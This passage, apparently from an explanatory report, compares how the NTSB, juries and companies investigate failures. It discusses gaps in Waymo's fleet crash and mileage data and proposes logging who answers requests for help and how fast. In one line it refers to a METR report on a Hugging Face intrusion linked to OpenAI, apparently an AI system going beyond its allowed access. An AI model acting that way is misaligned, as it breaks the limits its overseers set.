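An inquiry's purpose also affects its findings. The NTSB investigates to prevent the next accident, so it can criticise a state government that nobody is suing. A jury has to divide damages according to the law and the evidence each side presents. A company that investigates itself knows its own system best but has a reason to describe the failure as already fixed. METR's separate report on the Hugging Face intrusion is therefore more useful than another account from OpenAI would have been.

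Fleet records have the opposite weakness. Researchers can calculate from Waymo's mileage that its cars have fewer injury crashes, but the rates do not show who was supposed to answer a car's request for help or how long the answer took. The IIHS considers even the basic data too poor for continuous monitoring as fleets grow. Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of descriptions by hand, and they think this method will not be practical for larger fleets.

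For every crash, unplanned stop or request for help, companies could log who was meant to respond, whether they knew and how quickly they acted. To calculate rates, they could also log the miles driven and the number of requests that went well. Waymo could then estimate how often help arrives late and notice when many cars need it at once. OpenAI could do the same for alarms during its tests.

Federal rules do not currently require any American company to report even its mileage. Teoh and colleagues want monthly mileage figures for each area, with supervised and driverless miles reported separately. Waymo supports better reporting, and an industry association has proposed a national database, but legislation in Congress has stalled, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).
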